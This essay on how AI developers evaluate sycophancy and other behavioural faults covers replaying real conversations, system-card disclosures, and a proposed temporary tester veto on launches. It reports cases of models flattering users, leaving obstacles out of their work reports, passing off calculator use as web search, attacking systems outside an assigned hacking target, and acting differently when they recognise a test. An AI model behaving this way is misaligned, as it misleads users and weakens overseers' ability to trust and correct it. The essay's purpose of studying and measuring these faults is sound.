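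Small details of a test can also change the result. SycEval reported a difference between rebuttals that come before the model's answer and those that come after it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that most of this difference came from whether the rebuttal named a particular answer, not from its timing. Moving the instruction about answer format also changed how often models gave in. The models gave in at every strength of rebuttal, so the behaviour is real, but the paper warns that an untested detail can decide which model looks more sycophantic. An engineer comparing two versions should therefore try several wordings and check whether the ranking stays the same.

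### Sycophancy scores since April 2025

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to make sycophancy tests part of its release process, and developers have since reported large improvements. Anthropic, for example, reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. But in the Stanford audit, one of those models, Haiku 4.5, avoided siding with whoever asked in only 44% of cases in the chat product. The two tests are different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a model can improve greatly on its developer's own test and still be quite sycophantic in the product.

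System cards, the documents in which developers report their safety testing, now include some results on sycophancy and related behaviour. Anthropic has included a section on sycophancy in response to prompts that users provided. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance, in tests where simulated users held long conversations designed to provoke bad replies. The alignment results in OpenAI's launch announcement include hallucination and unauthorised actions but no sycophancy score, so its readers couldn't compare Astra with earlier models on the fault that caused the 2025 rollback.

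Outside evidence is less encouraging than the developers' figures. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study of weaknesses in language models. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. But three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with the user. Developers may have reduced the forms of sycophancy they test for while other forms increased.

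Training against a test may also create a new fault. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models add a caveat or small disagreement even when the right answer is a plain yes. Horn suggests that one possible reason is an effort to avoid sycophancy, and finds the habit irritating but less bad than GPT-4o's flattery. This is one user's impression, but it illustrates a weakness of sycophancy tests. A model that quibbles with everything gets an excellent score if the test counts only undeserved agreement.

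The same limit applies to tests of other faults. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face that centred on very difficult hacking exercises, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing such an exercise would attack systems outside the assigned target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to the launch announcement. OpenAI cautions in the system card that the test involves only two planted services and is limited evidence about other tasks.

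OpenAI's next models then got worse at something else. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that they performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI could see this decline because it had a test for it, but a new test catches a fault only if the fault resembles something people have already thought of.

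### Tests on real conversations

OpenAI now tests a candidate model by replaying users' conversations through it, which makes the testing depend less on what test writers imagine. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded its predictions before release so that it could not adjust them to fit the outcome. When a behaviour became much more or less common after release, the replays predicted the direction of the change better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did.

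The method would also have revealed a fault that OpenAI called calculator hacking, in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a web search. It was the only new kind of misalignment the company found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. One discovery is little evidence of how many unexpected faults the method would catch, but an ordinary benchmark would probably not have tested for this one.

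Replays are especially good for measuring a change in tone too gradual for testers to notice, such as a rise in flattery from 20% to 25%. If a program replays 10,000 conversations with each version, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.6 percentage points. Staff would still have to define flattery, and the judge that counts it would have to recognise it.

Models are also less likely to recognise a replay as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it recognised traditional evaluations almost every time. This matters because a model might behave better when it thinks someone is checking. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested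 to a choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Replays can also produce wrong predictions. A more capable model attracts different requests, so last month's conversations may not represent next month's. The largest prediction errors were about ten times the typical one, and OpenAI traced many of them to differences between the replay and the real product, such as web searches that no longer return the same results. If a replay predicts a jump in some fault, a manager still has to check that the replay setup didn't cause it.

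Users' complaints can also become test cases. OpenAI keeps conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details, and checks whether a new model repeats that error or makes another. The results show whether an update has fixed what people complained about, but not how often the model is wrong in ordinary use, because the cases are deliberately hard. A company could do the same with conversations in which testers or users found the model fawning.

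Outsiders can't easily repeat such tests because they generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. When OpenAI tried its method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests publishing both the predictions and the later results in system cards. Readers could then see how accurate a company's forecasts are without reading anyone's conversations.

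### What the companies promised and what they did

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block one. It also committed to blocking launches because of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if the A/B test looked good. Under this policy, concerns from a few testers can stop an update, which they could not do in April. OpenAI also planned an opt-in alpha phase for some releases.

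OpenAI's promise to communicate better is the easiest to check. The company had not actively announced the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle. In August 2026 it published *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a separate report on a ChatGPT update to an existing model. The report's safety tests used the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way.

Tests of behaviour also seem able to stop a model now. Before OpenAI let its staff use GPT-6 Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests that could block its use. Those tests were about unsafe actions, however. A promise about personality is harder to verify, because the public would probably never hear about it if testers stopped an update for being too flattering. OpenAI released Astra publicly to a limited set of organisations first, then to other customers over the following days.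 This staged rollout differs from asking volunteers for comments before deciding whether to launch.

A measured decline in behaviour doesn't automatically block a release at OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its tendency to omit obstacles, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 while disclosing that it did slightly worse than an earlier model on overall misaligned behaviour in an automated audit. Both decisions may have been right, since a new model can be worse in one respect and much better in others. But a policy that behaviour can block a launch does little to constrain releases unless the company says roughly how bad the behaviour would have to be.

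Anthropic's first promises, made in September 2025 after the three server bugs, were to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Seven months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting. But the new faults were in Claude Code's harness, and Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API and the servers were unaffected. In 2025 it had taken weeks to work out what was wrong with the servers. The earlier improvements may therefore have worked on the systems where Anthropic made them.

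The promises of April 2026 also closely match the latest faults. More staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, which addresses the hidden bug that erased Claude's reasoning. Every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations, which addresses the brevity instruction. Any change that might make Claude less intelligent would also get a gradual rollout and a "soak period", a trial run before wider release. The gradual rollout and soak period are the most useful against unexpected faults, because they give faults more time to appear while fewer people are affected.

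Outsiders can't easily check which version Anthropic's staff use, but the company's system cards now include informal evidence. Anthropic says the Claude Mythos Preview card of April 2026 added a largely qualitative section. A later card had a heading for informal reports from pilot use. If the company published such impressions for every model, including those that caused no trouble, readers could eventually compare them with what users found.

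### When the testers are happy and users are not

Early testers and benchmark scores both favored GPT-5 when OpenAI launched it in August 2025, three months after making its promises. By the reasoning in the example, OpenAI should have launched it, but many users were unhappy, and the company soon let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again.

Some of the complaints were about the withdrawal of GPT-4o, which was a separate decision. A company can release a better model and still harm people by removing one they had built their work or habits around. Keeping the old version available for a few months makes a mistaken launch less harmful, because users who are worse off with the new model can switch back. The company can also see who switches back and ask them why.

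A high return rate is harder to interpret if people return for the wrong reason. Users who missed GPT-4o's warmth may have missed the same quality that made it flatter them. Somebody has to judge whether the old manner was good for them, because neither return rates nor complaints can settle that.

### Should testers have a veto?

Supporters of a veto would let the expert testers, as a group, stop any launch that feels wrong until someone persuades them otherwise. They argue that a company that doesn't know why a model feels off doesn't understand what it is about to release. The original example supports them. At five major updates a year, roughly GPT-4o's pace, a veto would delay about 0.7 good updates a year and prevent a bad launch about once in seven years. In total, it would cause about 0.86 delays a year, including the justified ones, and prevent harm equivalent to 1.5 delays a year.

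Critics can reply that the veto would change the testers' behaviour. Testers will object more often if colleagues blame them for every bad launch they let through but never for a needless delay. If they objected to 80% of faulty updates and 40% of sound ones, the chance of a fault after an objection would fall to about 9.5%, and a veto would no longer be justified. Delay can also harm users, who wait longer for a model that might make fewer medical or legal mistakes.

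It is also hard to hold anyone accountable for a veto. If a tester says that a model feels wrong, engineers don't know what to fix and nobody can show that the tester was mistaken. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then goes by "vibes" when deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. He thinks the decisions are usually good, but he wants to know what result would have led to a different one. The complaint applies equally to a manager who overrules the testers, because deciding that good scores outweigh a bad feeling is also a judgement.

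A temporary veto would avoid most of these problems. Testers could stop a launch for, say, five working days. In that time, they would have to share the conversations that worried them and help write a test. If the test found nothing, or they couldn't say what to test, a named executive could launch the update but would have to record the reasons. Testers could therefore start an investigation on the basis of a vague concern, but couldn't block an update indefinitely.

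The company would also need to learn which testers' unease to act on. It would learn this slowly from real launches, because with five updates a year and a 5% fault rate it would see one bad update every four years on average. It could learn faster by training a few versions with deliberate faults, such as mild flattery or a habit of hiding bad news, and giving them to testers unlabelled among sound versions. After a few dozen trials, managers could estimate how often each tester objects to good and bad versions, and replace the 60% and 15% in the example with measured rates.
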